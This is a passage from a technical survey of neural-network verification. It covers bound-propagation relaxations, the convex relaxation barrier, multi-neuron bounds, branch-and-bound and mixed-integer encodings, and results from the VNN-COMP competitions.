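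| Method | Area | Cost in depth L and width n | Ten layers of 1,000 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 12 | 2Ln² | 2 × 10⁷ multiplications |
| Zonotopes | 3 | L²n³/2 | 5 × 10¹⁰ |
| Linear bounds | 2 | L²n³/2 per direction | 10¹¹ |
| Optimised linear bounds | depends on α | as above, times the number of gradient steps | 10¹³ for 100 steps |
| Triangle linear program | 1.5 | 2Ln linear programs | 20,000 programs, with up to 10,000 neurons each |

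A smaller area usually gives a better bound, but not always. In the hand-checked network, the true output lies between 0 and 2, and intervals give 0 to 4. A zonotope improves the upper limit to 3 but worsens the lower limit to −1, because the bottom edge of its parallelogram passes below zero.

### How errors grow with depth

The tent map shows how quickly small errors can multiply. It is the function

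T(x) = 2ReLU(x) − 4ReLU(x − 1/2),

which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1/2, and falls back to 0 as x goes on to 1. Since T maps the interval [0, 1] onto itself, a network that applies it k times still has outputs from 0 to 1.

Intervals lose this after one layer. On [0, 1], the first ReLU lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 1/2, so the computed range is [−2, 2]. The lower limit combines ReLU(x) = 0 with ReLU(x − 1/2) = 1/2, which no single x can produce. In later layers, an upper limit u becomes 2u, and the new lower limit is −4(u − 1/2) = 2 − 4u. After k layers, the interval is

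[2 − 2ᵏ⁺¹, 2ᵏ].

Linear bounds do better but still grow exponentially. On [0, 1], the first neuron is stable and the second has l = −1/2 and u = 1/2. Its upper line is y ≤ x/2, so T(x) ≥ 2x − 4(x/2) = 0, which is exact. The lower line y ≥ α(x − 1/2) gives

T(x) ≤ (2 − 4α)x + 2α.

With α = 0 or α = 1, the largest value is 2, twice the true maximum. If ties go to slope 1, the range after k ≥ 2 layers is [−2ᵏ⁻¹, 2ᵏ⁻¹], which is about a third as wide as the interval. If ties go to slope 0, the range is wider. After three layers, for example, it is [−6, 4] instead of [−4, 4].

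With α = 1/2, the same formula gives T(x) ≤ 1. The computed range is exactly [0, 1], so the next layer starts from the correct input range and the same calculation works at every depth. An optimiser can find this slope. The triangle program's two lower inequalities together also imply T(x) ≤ 1.

| Layers | True range | Intervals | Linear bounds, slope 0 or 1 | Zonotopes, optimised linear bounds, triangle program |
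|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0, 1] | [−2, 2] | [0, 2] | [0, 1] |
| 2 | [0, 1] | [−6, 4] | [−2, 2] | [0, 1] |
| 3 | [0, 1] | [−14, 8] | [−4, 4] | [0, 1] |
| 5 | [0, 1] | [−62, 32] | [−16, 16] | [0, 1] |
| 10 | [0, 1] | [−2046, 1024] | [−512, 512] | [0, 1] |

Zonotopes are exact here because their fixed slope, u/(u − l), happens to be 1/2. On the input range [0, 0.9], they give an upper bound of about 1.09 after one layer, while the triangle program still gives 1. Ten applications of the tent map produce 1,024 linear regions, yet three of the methods bound all of them exactly without splitting any cases, so a network with many regions isn't necessarily hard to bound.

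### The single-neuron barrier

The triangle program is exact on the tent map but not on the hand-checked network. Both hidden neurons there have inputs between −2 and 2, so the upper edges are h₁ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 and h₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1. Adding them gives f ≤ x₁ + 2 ≤ 3, while the true maximum is 2. The program still cannot prove f ≤ 2.5, and choosing different slopes for the lower bounds won't help because the looseness comes from the upper edges.

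In 2019, researchers did not know how much this mattered in practice. Most fast verifiers used rough approximations to the triangle program, so their poor results might have come from the approximations. To find out, Salman and colleagues solved the triangle program exactly, using separate linear programs to bound each hidden neuron. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 processor nodes.

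They measured robust error, the share of test images that the network misclassifies or could misclassify after an allowed change. Proofs of robustness give an upper bound on this share, and successful attacks give a lower bound. The comparison also included a fast linear-bound algorithm by Eric Wong and Zico Kolter, and an exact solver with a one-hour time limit. The table shows results for networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Where the exact solver ran out of time, its result is a range.

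| Training | Distance ε | Robust error, exact solver | Upper bound, triangle program | Upper bound, fast linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.03 | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| With adversarial examples | 0.1 | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| With a linear relaxation | 0.1 | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

For the network trained with adversarial examples, the triangle program lowered the fast method's bound by about 10 percentage points, but the new bound was still 27 points above the exact solver's upper limit. For at least 27 percent of the test images, therefore, the network was provably robust but the triangle program could not prove it. The gap was under 3 points for the network trained with a linear relaxation, so its size depends heavily on training.

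A second experiment compared the largest distance at which each method could prove robustness with the smallest distance at which projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack, found a counterexample. On MNIST, the attack's distance was 1.5 to 5 times larger for networks with standard or adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it was 1.5 to 2 times larger. These results cover only ten images from each dataset, and part of the gap may come from the attack missing closer counterexamples, a problem the exact solver's results do not have.

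Salman and colleagues also proved that many verifiers based on dual optimisation face the same limit. They attributed the loose bounds to ignored correlations within a layer, errors carried over from earlier layers, and the error that each unstable neuron adds.

### Using more information about each neuron

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past this limit, while still bounding one neuron at a time, by using a neuron's separate inputs instead of only their weighted sum. In the hand-checked network, for example, x₁ ≤ 1, so the first neuron satisfies h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) ≤ 1 + x₂, and likewise h₂ ≤ 1 − x₂. Adding these gives f ≤ 2, which is exact. In the paper's experiments, a fast algorithm based on such inequalities proved more than the best possible triangle-based method.

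Some errors remain until the verifier bounds several neurons together. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) gives a small example, the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) for x between −1 and 1, whose output is always zero. The triangle relaxation lets the two identical neurons take different values. At x = 0 each can lie anywhere between 0 and 1/2, so the computed range is [−1/2, 1/2]. A multi-neuron relaxation uses inequalities that contain both outputs, which here force the outputs to be equal and so prove that their difference is zero.

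The tightest relaxation of a whole group is the smallest convex set that contains every possible combination of its inputs and outputs. Finding this set can take time exponential in the number of unstable neurons, so practical tools use small groups or looser inequalities. Semidefinite relaxations also account for interactions between neurons.

### What relaxations can prove exactly

A network's designer can sometimes avoid loose bounds by choosing different weights that compute the same function. Expressivity results establish which functions have at least one network that a given relaxation bounds exactly.

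Interval bounds are the most limited. Mirman, Baader and Vechev proved that for some continuous piecewise linear functions, interval bounds are inexact on every finite ReLU network that computes them. But for any such function and any error tolerance, some network approximates the function and has interval bounds within that tolerance. This does not mean that ordinary training will find such a network.

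*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) shows that every convex piecewise linear function of one input can be encoded by a network that DeepPoly bounds exactly. The same is true of the triangle relaxation, which bounds exponentially more of these networks exactly than DeepPoly does. With multi-neuron relaxations, a single-layer network is enough to encode and exactly bound any piecewise linear function of one input, convex or not.

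With two inputs, single-neuron relaxations fail on a very simple function, the larger of two numbers. The usual network computes max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). For inputs between 0 and 1, the triangle gives

max(x₁, x₂) ≤ x₂ + (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2 ≤ 1.5,

although the true maximum is 1. No choice of weights or layers avoids the problem, since the triangle relaxation cannot exactly bound any ReLU network that computes this function on the square.

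Mao and colleagues show that a modest extension is enough: relating one neuron's output to all the inputs of its layer. This adds the inequality ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂ and gives the exact maximum of 1. Chaining copies of the same network extends the result to the maximum of any number of inputs. With single-neuron bounds, a verifier that splits cases could need 2ᵈ⁻¹ cases for d inputs.

Even the strongest multi-neuron relaxation is inexact on some networks. Suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1, and its first layer computes u₁ = ReLU(x + 1) and u₂ = ReLU(x). As x increases, the pair (u₁, u₂) moves in a straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 0), then in another to (2, 1). The next layer computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1/2|, using two ReLUs for each absolute value. This sum is at least 1/2 everywhere on the path. But the smallest convex set containing the path also includes (1, 1/2), the midpoint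 between the path's ends, where the sum is 0. A method that relaxes one layer at a time treats this unreachable point as a possible input to the next layer, so it cannot prove a lower bound above 0. Multiplying the output weights by 1,000 increases the error from 1/2 to 500.

Relaxing several layers together doesn't remove the limit. Mao and colleagues insert layers that pass their inputs on unchanged, until no group of layers relaxed together covers both halves of the example. This works for any relaxation that covers a fixed fraction of the layers, as long as that fraction is below 100 percent. They call the result a universal convex barrier and extend it to sigmoid and tanh activations.

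Their positive result is that every continuous piecewise linear function can be represented by at least one ReLU network that a relaxation of whole layers bounds exactly. The proof adds a small network that clips the output to its true minimum and maximum. This is not practical, because it requires the numbers that the verifier is trying to find.

### Joint bounds for only a few neurons

Bounding all neurons jointly is slow, but bounding them one at a time is often too loose. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) instead computes joint bounds for only a few neurons at a time. The method starts with DeepPoly and scores each unstable neuron, using a score adapted from rules for choosing where to split cases. It then selects two or three neurons from the layer with the highest total score and computes joint inequalities for them. Each neuron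 gets a coefficient of −1, 0 or 1, with at least two coefficients non-zero. The groups are kept small because the number of possible combinations grows quickly, from 4 for two neurons to 20 for three and 72 for four. Linear programs then use the new inequalities to tighten the neurons' ranges, and the process repeats up to ten times.

Shmuel and Katz added this step to Marabou, a complete verifier, and used it only before the first case split. DeepPoly provided the bounds after that. They compared this combination with DeepPoly alone and with their own version that computes joint bounds for nearly all neurons. The tests covered 344 local robustness problems on six MNIST networks with 280 to 800 hidden neurons. Several of the networks use leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small number instead of replacing them with zero. Each run had two processor cores, 4 gigabytes of memory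 and a time limit of 14,100 seconds.

| Network | Problems | Solved, a few neurons | Solved, DeepPoly alone | Solved, nearly all neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU, 5 layers of 100 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 40 |
| Leaky ReLU, 8 layers of 100 | 100 | 98 | 33 | 0 |
| Leaky ReLU, 14 layers of 28 | 36 | 29 | 26 | 0 |
| ReLU, sign and max | 36 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| ReLU, multiplication and softmax | 36 | 29 | 10 | 36 |
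| Leaky ReLU and sigmoid | 36 | 27 | 18 | 18 |
| Total | 344 | 301 | 202 | 94 |

The partial method solved 99 more problems than DeepPoly alone, 65 of them on the eight-layer network. On the network with multiplication and softmax, bounding nearly all neurons worked best, so using fewer joint bounds is not always better. The partial method averaged 619 seconds, DeepPoly 751 and bounding nearly all neurons 4,622, but each average covers only the problems that method solved, so the times are not directly comparable. DeepPoly alone was also faster on many easy problems. The experiments did not include larger images, graphics cards or a comparison with α,β-CROWN, so it is unclear whether the gain would carry over to the strongest tools.

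### Telling looseness from a real violation

Shmuel and Katz give an example of a proof that fails only because the bound is loose. The network has two inputs between −1 and 1 and an output that must not be negative. DeepPoly's lower bound on the output is −0.15, which is too low to prove the property. The joint bounds raise it to 0.1, which is enough. The true minimum, which is easy to work out by hand for such a small network, is 16.1. A slightly negative lower bound therefore does not mean that the output itself comes close to being negative.

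The quickest test is to run the real network on the input where the relaxed bound is worst. For a lower bound of the form Ax + c, each input takes its lowest allowed value if its coefficient is positive and its highest if the coefficient is negative. If the network's output at this point is forbidden, the point is a counterexample. Otherwise, the bound is loose there, but another input could still produce a forbidden output. In the hand-checked network, the bound f ≤ x₁ + 2 is worst at x₁ = 1, where the real output is 2. This is below the limit of 2.5, so the test finds no violation.

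An attack such as PGD can then search the rest of the input set. The true extreme value lies between the most extreme output the attack finds and the relaxed bound, which here means between 2 and 3. If the attack's outputs stay far from the limit after many restarts and the bound is only just beyond it, the bound is more likely to be loose than the violation real. When tools disagreed in the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues accepted a claimed violation only if the tool supplied a valid counterexample.

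To find where the bounds become loose, a practitioner can run the network on a few thousand allowed inputs, record the smallest and largest value of each neuron, and compare them with the verifier's ranges. For five tent maps, the samples would stay between 0 and 1, while intervals give [−62, 32]. Samples can miss rare values, so a mismatch at one neuron proves little, but if the ratio of computed to observed width grows steadily from layer to layer, that is a strong sign of accumulated error. Many neurons that count as unstable but never change sign in the samples also suggest accumulated error.

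The pattern also suggests what to try next. If the ranges become too wide in the early layers, optimised slopes or linear programs for those layers may help. If the ranges are accurate but the output bound is still loose, the cause is more likely to be correlations between neurons, which require joint inequalities to capture. Sound tightening never excludes a real counterexample, so if the tightened bound meets the required limit, the property is proved. If it does not, and no attack finds a counterexample, the result remains inconclusive until a complete method decides it.

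## Splitting cases to get an exact answer

When a bound is too loose to determine whether a specification holds, a complete verifier splits the problem into smaller ones, on which the same relaxation is tighter. Most modern complete verifiers do this with branch and bound.

### Branch and bound step by step

The method keeps a list of open problems, which at first contains only the original one, and repeats four steps:

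1. Take a problem from the list and compute a sound bound on its output.
2. If the bound meets the specification, discard the problem as proved.
3. Otherwise, run the real network on the input where the bound is worst. If the output is forbidden, stop and report a counterexample.
4. If it is allowed, split the problem in two and add both halves to the list. The split either fixes one unstable neuron as active in one half and inactive in the other, or cuts the range of one input coordinate.

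If the list becomes empty, the specification holds.

The hand-checked network, f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) on the square from −1 to 1, needs five bounds to prove f ≤ 2.5 with the triangle relaxation:

| Problem | Bound on f | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No neuron fixed | x₁ + 2 ≤ 3 | split on h₁ |
| h₁ inactive | (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 ≤ 2 | proved |
| h₁ active | (3x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 ≤ 3 | split on h₂ |
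| h₁ active, h₂ active | 2x₁ ≤ 2 | proved |
| h₁ active, h₂ inactive | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2 | proved |

The second row covers both states of h₂, so the tree ends in three cases instead of four. Step 3 produced no counterexample for either of the two problems that needed a split.

The method is sound because the two halves of each split cover the whole problem. Splitting on neurons is also complete because a linear program finds the exact maximum once every unstable neuron is fixed.

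The choice of which neuron to split affects the size of the tree. Two common rules, BaBSR and FSB, pass the output's coefficients back through the layers and estimate how much the bound would improve if a neuron were treated exactly. Apart from a correction for the bias, the estimate is the size of the neuron's coefficient times its triangle gap, −ul/(u − l). It is zero if the sign of the coefficient already places the relaxed neuron on the true ReLU.

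### How many cases the search visits

Searching a full tree of 2ⁿ cases requires computing 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 bounds, or about 2.1 million for n = 20 unstable neurons. The search usually needs far fewer. With 20 unstable neurons, proving a branch after five splits removes up to 2¹⁵ = 32,768 cases. Many of the other cases contain no input, and, as with Reluplex, a few splits often make the remaining neurons stable.

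*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) measured branch-and-bound trees for 690 local robustness problems on networks with 512 to 6,756 ReLUs. More than half of the trees had between 50 and 1,000 nodes. Many of the full trees would be larger, because the paper's basic verifier solved only 276 of the problems within 1,000 seconds, and the count for an unfinished tree includes only the nodes the search had reached.

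The total number of neurons is a poor guide to how long verification takes. Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025), in *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection*, ran α,β-CROWN on two image classifiers. It decided every test image for a network with 107,496 ReLUs, taking 2 seconds on average. For a network with 500 ReLUs, it left half the images undecided with a limit of 2,000 seconds per image. The larger network had been trained in a way that makes verification easy, but it classified only 29 percent of images correctly.

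More time helps little once the search tree grows exponentially. On the 500-ReLU network, raising the time limit from 10 to 2,000 seconds increased the share of images proved robust from 33 to 40 percent. If every branch has to be split, 200 times as much time allows fewer than eight extra levels, since 2⁸ = 256. Liao and colleagues expect specifications that cover the whole input space to make almost every ReLU unstable, which would make them even harder to verify.

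### Splitting inputs or neurons

Splitting the inputs of the hand-checked network also takes five bounds. The half with x₁ ≤ 0 has a bound of 4/3, so it needs no further splitting. The half with x₁ ≥ 0 has a bound of 8/3, so we split it again at x₂ = 0, and both quarters reach exactly 2.5.

Neuron splitting does better than input splitting when the limit is closer to the true maximum. Every final case in the neuron tree has a bound of 2, so the same tree also proves f ≤ 2. Input splitting never proves f ≤ 2 with this relaxation, because any box that contains the corner (1, 1) leaves h₂ unstable. If that box is a square with side s, its bound is 2 + s/2. To prove f ≤ 2.1, repeated halving has to reach s = 1/8 near the corner.

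Input splitting works for any activation function, and one cut narrows the ranges of many neurons at once. But the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, as with a grid of test points. Input splitting therefore suits networks with few inputs, while neuron splitting suits image classifiers, as long as the number of unstable neurons is moderate. The tool PyRAT, for example, splits inputs on smaller problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks, according to its team's description in the report by Kaulen and colleagues. Another tool, CORA, splits both at the same time.

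### One binary variable per unstable neuron

Instead of writing its own search, a verifier can pass the problem to a solver for mixed-integer linear programs, which are linear programs in which some variables must be whole numbers. For a neuron with input z between l and u, where l < 0 < u, the output y = ReLU(z) needs one variable a that is either 0 or 1:

y ≥ z, y ≥ 0, y ≤ ua, y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

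The encoding is exact. If a = 1, the first and last inequalities give y = z. If a = 0, the middle two give y = 0, and the first then requires z ≤ 0.

If a can take any value between 0 and 1, y is largest where the last two limits are equal, at a = (z − l)/(u − l). This gives y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), the upper edge of the triangle. The solver therefore starts from the triangle program and gets an exact answer by splitting on the binary variables, which is again branch and bound.

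A partial encoding makes only K of the variables binary and leaves the rest relaxed. The result is sound but may be loose, and the solver checks at most 2ᴷ combinations. Liao and colleagues solve many such small programs, one or two for each neuron, going layer by layer so that each layer starts from accurate ranges. The table shows the effect on the third layer of the 500-ReLU network for one image.

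| Binary variables | Time (seconds) | Average width of a neuron's range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6 | 1.76 |
| 10 | 22.5 | 1.37 |
| 20 | 42.1 | 1.15 |
| 25 | 139.9 | 1.06 |
| 29 | 373.1 | 1.00 |
| 116 (all) | 3,300 | 0.90 |

Twenty binary variables give about 71 percent of the possible narrowing of the ranges in just over 1 percent of the time. Adding more variables increases the time quickly but hardly narrows the ranges further.

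This works only with the right choice of neurons. Liao and colleagues solve the fully relaxed program once and use the solution to score each neuron. For a neuron in the layer just before the target, the score is its weight times the difference between its relaxed output and the true ReLU of its input. For earlier neurons, they pass this difference forward through the layers. They prove that the score is never smaller than the real improvement from making that one neuron exact, so a neuron with a score of zero can safely stay relaxed. But the score can overestimate the improvement. In the hand-checked network, the relaxed solution at (1, 1) has h₂ = 1 instead of 0, which gives h₂ a score of 1, although making h₂ alone exact leaves the bound at 3. In a test on a convolutional network, an older rule based on weights and ranges needed about six times as many binary variables as this score to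 reach the same accuracy.

Liao and colleagues' verifier runs α,β-CROWN for 10 or 30 seconds, then uses partial encodings on the images still undecided. On six hard networks, with 100 images each, it left 8 to 15 percent of images undecided, compared with 20 to 58 percent for α,β-CROWN alone with a 2,000-second limit. On the 500-ReLU network, the undecided share fell from 50 to 13 percent and the average time from 1,026 to 46 seconds. An older variant of β-CROWN that computes exact ranges for some neurons also reached 13 percent there, in 92 seconds, but it did not scale to the two largest networks. The comparison leaves out the version of α,β-CROWN that gets extra inequalities from the commercial solver CPLEX, which they did not have.

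### Can an encoding use fewer binary variables?

Xu, Zhang and Du (2026) argue in *SART* that some unstable neurons need no binary variable. They write ReLU(z) = (z + |z|)/2 and check whether a smaller or larger |z| would improve the objective. If smaller is better, the solver finds the true absolute value without a binary variable. If larger is better, a binary variable is needed to keep the solver from using a value above the true one.

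In the last hidden layer, whether a neuron needs a binary variable depends on the sign of its output weight and on whether the solver is minimising or maximising. Both output weights in the hand-checked network are +1, so finding the minimum of f needs no binary variables and finding the maximum needs two. Solving both problems takes two binary variables instead of the usual four, which is the 50 percent reduction that Xu and colleagues report. This figure applies only to the last hidden layer and counts the two problems together. A robustness proof needs only the minimum of each score difference, so the reduction in that layer can range from none to all of its binary variables.

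They also state a theorem that no sound and complete encoding can use fewer binary variables than SART unless P = NP. This is too strong if it covers every network and every possible encoding. Two neurons that receive the same input can share one binary variable, in any layer. An encoding can also number the linear regions instead of the neurons. One hidden layer of 100 neurons with two inputs has at most 5,051 regions, so 13 binary variables are enough to pick one (2¹³ = 8,192), although listing the regions makes the program much larger. Assuming P ≠ NP rules out a polynomial-time method for all networks, but an encoding could still halve the number of binary variables, since 2 to the power n/2 is still exponential. The theorem is more plausible if limited to encodings that handle each absolute value separately.

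SART's measured gains are modest. Xu and colleagues compared it with a standard encoding on ten small networks, using 100 images per network and a limit of 2,000 seconds. SART solved one to six more problems per network and reduced the average time, counting timeouts, by 1.8 to 23.5 percent. Both encodings use a single constant, the larger of |l| and |u|, whereas the encoding above uses l and u separately. For l = −1 and u = 3, using a single constant doubles the relaxation's gap at z = 0 from 0.75 to 1.5. A solver may correct this automatically, but the test does not show that SART outperforms the tightest standard encoding.

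Their complete verifier, LayerABS, is much faster than older mixed-integer tools, but mostly for reasons other than SART. On a network with six layers of 100 neurons, it averaged 440 seconds, compared with 925 for the tool MIPVerify. LayerABS with the standard encoding took 465 seconds, so SART accounts for about 25 of the 485 seconds saved. Most of the rest probably comes from the quick-to-compute bounds LayerABS finds before it uses any binary variables. Liao and colleagues had already noted that using an exact encoding for a neuron with a favourable sign does not improve the bound. A good solver may therefore rarely split on the variables that SART removes.

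### Better bounds inside each branch

A mixed-integer solver handles split conditions as ordinary constraints, but plain bound propagation applies only part of their effect. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are each at most 1, and a branch fixes a neuron with input x₁ + x₂ as inactive. Bound propagation replaces the neuron's output with zero but still includes inputs where x₁ + x₂ is positive. Its upper bound on 2x₁ + x₂ is therefore 3, reached at the corner (1, 1), which lies outside the branch.

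β-CROWN adds a multiplier β ≥ 0 for each split. Since x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 in this branch, subtracting β(x₁ + x₂) can only raise the expression, so

2x₁ + x₂ ≤ (2 − β)x₁ + (1 − β)x₂.

With β = 1, the right-hand side is x₁, and the bound falls from 3 to 1, the exact maximum. Every non-negative β gives a valid bound, so a program can improve β and the slopes α together by gradient steps, without solving a linear program. It can do this for many branches in parallel on a graphics card.

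GCP-CROWN extends this to cutting planes, which are linear inequalities that hold for every exact solution but exclude some relaxed ones. Each cut gets its own multiplier. Liao and colleagues quote published results for a CIFAR-10 network with 16,634 ReLUs. β-CROWN proved 46.5 percent of images robust in 32 seconds on average, and GCP-CROWN proved 48.5 percent in 58 seconds. At most 65 percent could be robust, because attacks succeeded on the rest.

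BICCOS takes its cuts from branches that the search has already proved. In the tree above, the case with h₁ active and h₂ inactive contains no counterexample. If the binary variables a₁ and a₂ equal 1 when h₁ and h₂ are active, any counterexample must satisfy a₁ + (1 − a₂) ≤ 1, which simplifies to a₁ ≤ a₂. The verifier can use this inequality in every other branch. BICCOS also tries to remove conditions from a proved case, because a cut with fewer conditions excludes more cases.

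Clip-and-Verify, which the α,β-CROWN team added in 2025, discards the part of a problem's input region that a linear bound has already proved, then recomputes the neurons' ranges on what is left. In the hand-checked network, the first bound was f ≤ x₁ + 2. Inputs with x₁ ≤ 0.5 therefore already satisfy f ≤ 2.5, and only those with x₁ between 0.5 and 1 remain. Both neurons now have inputs between −0.5 and 2, so the upper edges of their triangles add up to

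f ≤ 1.6x₁ + 0.8 ≤ 2.4.

This proves the specification with two bounds and no splits. The gain on real problems depends on how much of the region the first bound removes. In the report by Kaulen and colleagues, the α,β-CROWN team states that the method cut problem size and total running time by more than 50 percent on networks that serve as Lyapunov functions, which prove that a controlled system settles into a safe state. This figure is the team's own, and problems of this type have few inputs.

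### Learning from cases that fail

Another approach, satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), treats each neuron's state as a true-or-false variable. It combines a logic solver with a second program that checks numerical constraints. The logic solver proposes a combination of neuron states, and the second program checks whether any input that produces those states could be a counterexample. If not, the solver records the combination as a conflict and never tries it again.

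For f ≤ 2.5 in the hand-checked network, the branch with h₁ inactive fails, so the solver records that h₁ must be active. The branch with h₁ active and h₂ inactive also fails, so it records that an active h₁ requires an active h₂. Only the combination with both neurons active remains to be checked. In a larger network, a conflict among three neurons can rule out branches that differ in the states of hundreds of other neurons. The tool NeuralSAT, which placed second in the 2025 competition, uses this method.

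A verifier can also keep conflicts from one query to the next. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues prove in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) that this is sound if the new query uses the same network, its input set lies inside the old one, and its forbidden outputs are all among the old ones. A combination that could not produce a forbidden output before still cannot. Conflicts from a robustness query at distance 0.05 therefore remain valid at 0.03, but may not at 0.08.

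Conflict reuse was added to Marabou and tested on three tasks. The first was a binary search for the largest distance at which a classifier of handwritten digits is robust. The average time fell from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, and the number of solved inputs rose from 160 to 185 out of 1,000. The second task used input splitting on 491 queries about a spacecraft docking controller. When a query timed out, the verifier split it in two by halving its widest input range, then reused its conflicts on both halves. The average time fell from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds. The third task looked for a minimal set of pixels that determines a traffic-sign classifier's answer. Only 70 of 1,000 inputs produced conflicts that could be reused, and for those the average set shrank only from 848.5 to 844.2 pixels. Reuse therefore helps most when many queries are nested and the first ones are hard enough to produce conflicts.

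### Choosing which branch to search first

One counterexample is enough to show that a specification fails, so the order of the search can matter a great deal. The basic verifier that Zhang and colleagues used takes problems in the order they were created. Their method, Oliva, gives each open problem a score that rises with its depth in the tree and with how far its bound violates the specification. Deeper problems have fewer relaxed neurons, so a violation there is more likely to be real. One version always follows the highest score, while another sometimes picks a less promising branch at random, but less often as the search continues.

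The greedy version solved 539 of the 690 problems within 1,000 seconds, compared with 276 for the basic verifier and 307 for α,β-CROWN. Its median speed-up over the basic verifier was 2.2 times, and its largest was about 81 times. All tools ran on a machine with eight processor cores, although α,β-CROWN is designed for graphics cards. Zhang and colleagues chose the distance for each image so that their basic verifier had to split at least once, which excluded easy problems.

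When a specification holds, the verifier has to prove every branch. If the rule for choosing which neuron to split depends only on the current branch, the tree is the same in any order, so changing the order cannot shorten the proof. The large speed-ups must therefore come mainly from violated specifications, and Zhang and colleagues report that Oliva is especially efficient on those.

### The same function at a different cost

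Two networks can compute the same function but need very different amounts of work to verify. On the points within 0.25 of (0.75, 0), both neurons in the hand-checked network are always active and f = 2x₁, so a single bound gives f ≤ 2.

Now let t = x₁ + x₂ − 0.75, which lies between −0.5 and 0.5 on this small square, and replace the first neuron's input by

x₁ + x₂ = 0.75 + ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t).

This is true for every t because one of the two ReLUs is always zero. We can do the same for x₁ − x₂, then apply the original ReLUs to the results in a further layer. The new network computes the same function on every input, and the original neurons are still stable on the small square, but the network has four unstable neurons instead of none.

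The triangle relaxation gives f ≤ 2.25 for the new network. If the specification is f ≤ 2.1, the verifier has to split. Fixing t as negative gives a bound of 2, which meets the specification. Fixing t as positive leaves the bound at 2.25, so the verifier splits again, on the pair that replaced x₁ − x₂, and both remaining cases come down to 2. The proof requires five bounds instead of one. Rewriting k neurons this way adds 2k unstable neurons, and if their switching points are independent, the input set can contain 2ᵏ combinations of states where there was previously one.

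ReluSplitter, a tool whose networks were among the benchmarks of the 2025 competition, uses this idea to produce hard test problems. It makes stable neurons unstable without changing what the network computes. A verifier that recognised each pair ReLU(t) and ReLU(−t) could remove much of the added difficulty, because the two always switch together and need only one binary variable.

Estimating how much computation a proof will take therefore requires the actual weights and the input set, not just the function or the number of neurons. One pass of bound propagation counts the unstable neurons. That count caps the depth of the tree, but the number of branches visited also depends on how far the true maximum is below the limit being proved.

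## How large a network current tools can verify

In claims about verified networks, size usually means the number of parameters (weights and biases), which is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. In the 2025 competition, the winning tool decided every problem on a network with 138 million parameters, but left 75 of 200 problems undecided on two networks with fewer than 80,000 parameters each.

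### How the competition works

VNN-COMP 2026 had thirteen tools in its main track, and Ladner and colleagues report that the organisers ran all of them on rented Amazon machines. Wooding (2026) had announced in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* that procedures would be similar to those of the previous few years. The figures below for individual benchmarks come from the 2025 edition, as reported by Kaulen and colleagues.

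Seven tools competed in 2025, on 16 benchmarks in the main track and 9 in an extended track. A benchmark is a set of related problems, each with a network, a specification and a time limit. The time limits within a benchmark can total at most six hours, so the 186 ACAS Xu problems get 116 seconds each. Each team chose one of three machines of equal cost. One had 64 virtual processor cores and no graphics card, and the others had 8 or 32 cores and a single graphics card with 16 or 24 gigabytes of memory. A tool might solve a problem it left undecided if it had a whole day.

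A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer, and gets 0 for no answer. On each benchmark, the tool with the most points scores 100 and the others score in proportion to their points, so a perfect total across the main track's 16 benchmarks is 1,600.

The organisers published two rankings. The strict one accepts a counterexample only if the output breaks the specification when the organisers rerun the network. The other also accepts outputs that fall short of breaking it by up to 10⁻⁶.

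| Tool | Score, strict | Score, with tolerance | Wrong answers, strict | Wrong answers, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 1,600.0 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,360.1 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,218.5 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 954.6 | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 697.3 | 0 | 19 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 740.8 | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 529.0 | 55 | 437 |

α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of the 2,699 problems in the main track, or 95 percent. However, 1,080 of these problems belong to one benchmark, safeNLP, whose two networks have only about 4,000 parameters each.

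### Why parameter count misleads

The next table gives α,β-CROWN's results on nine benchmarks from both tracks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Proved | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control certificates (cersyve) | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| Image classifiers (CORA) | 575,000–1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 22 | 131 | 27 |
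| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 0 | 43 | 2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| Image generators (cGAN) | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 9 | 12 | 0 |
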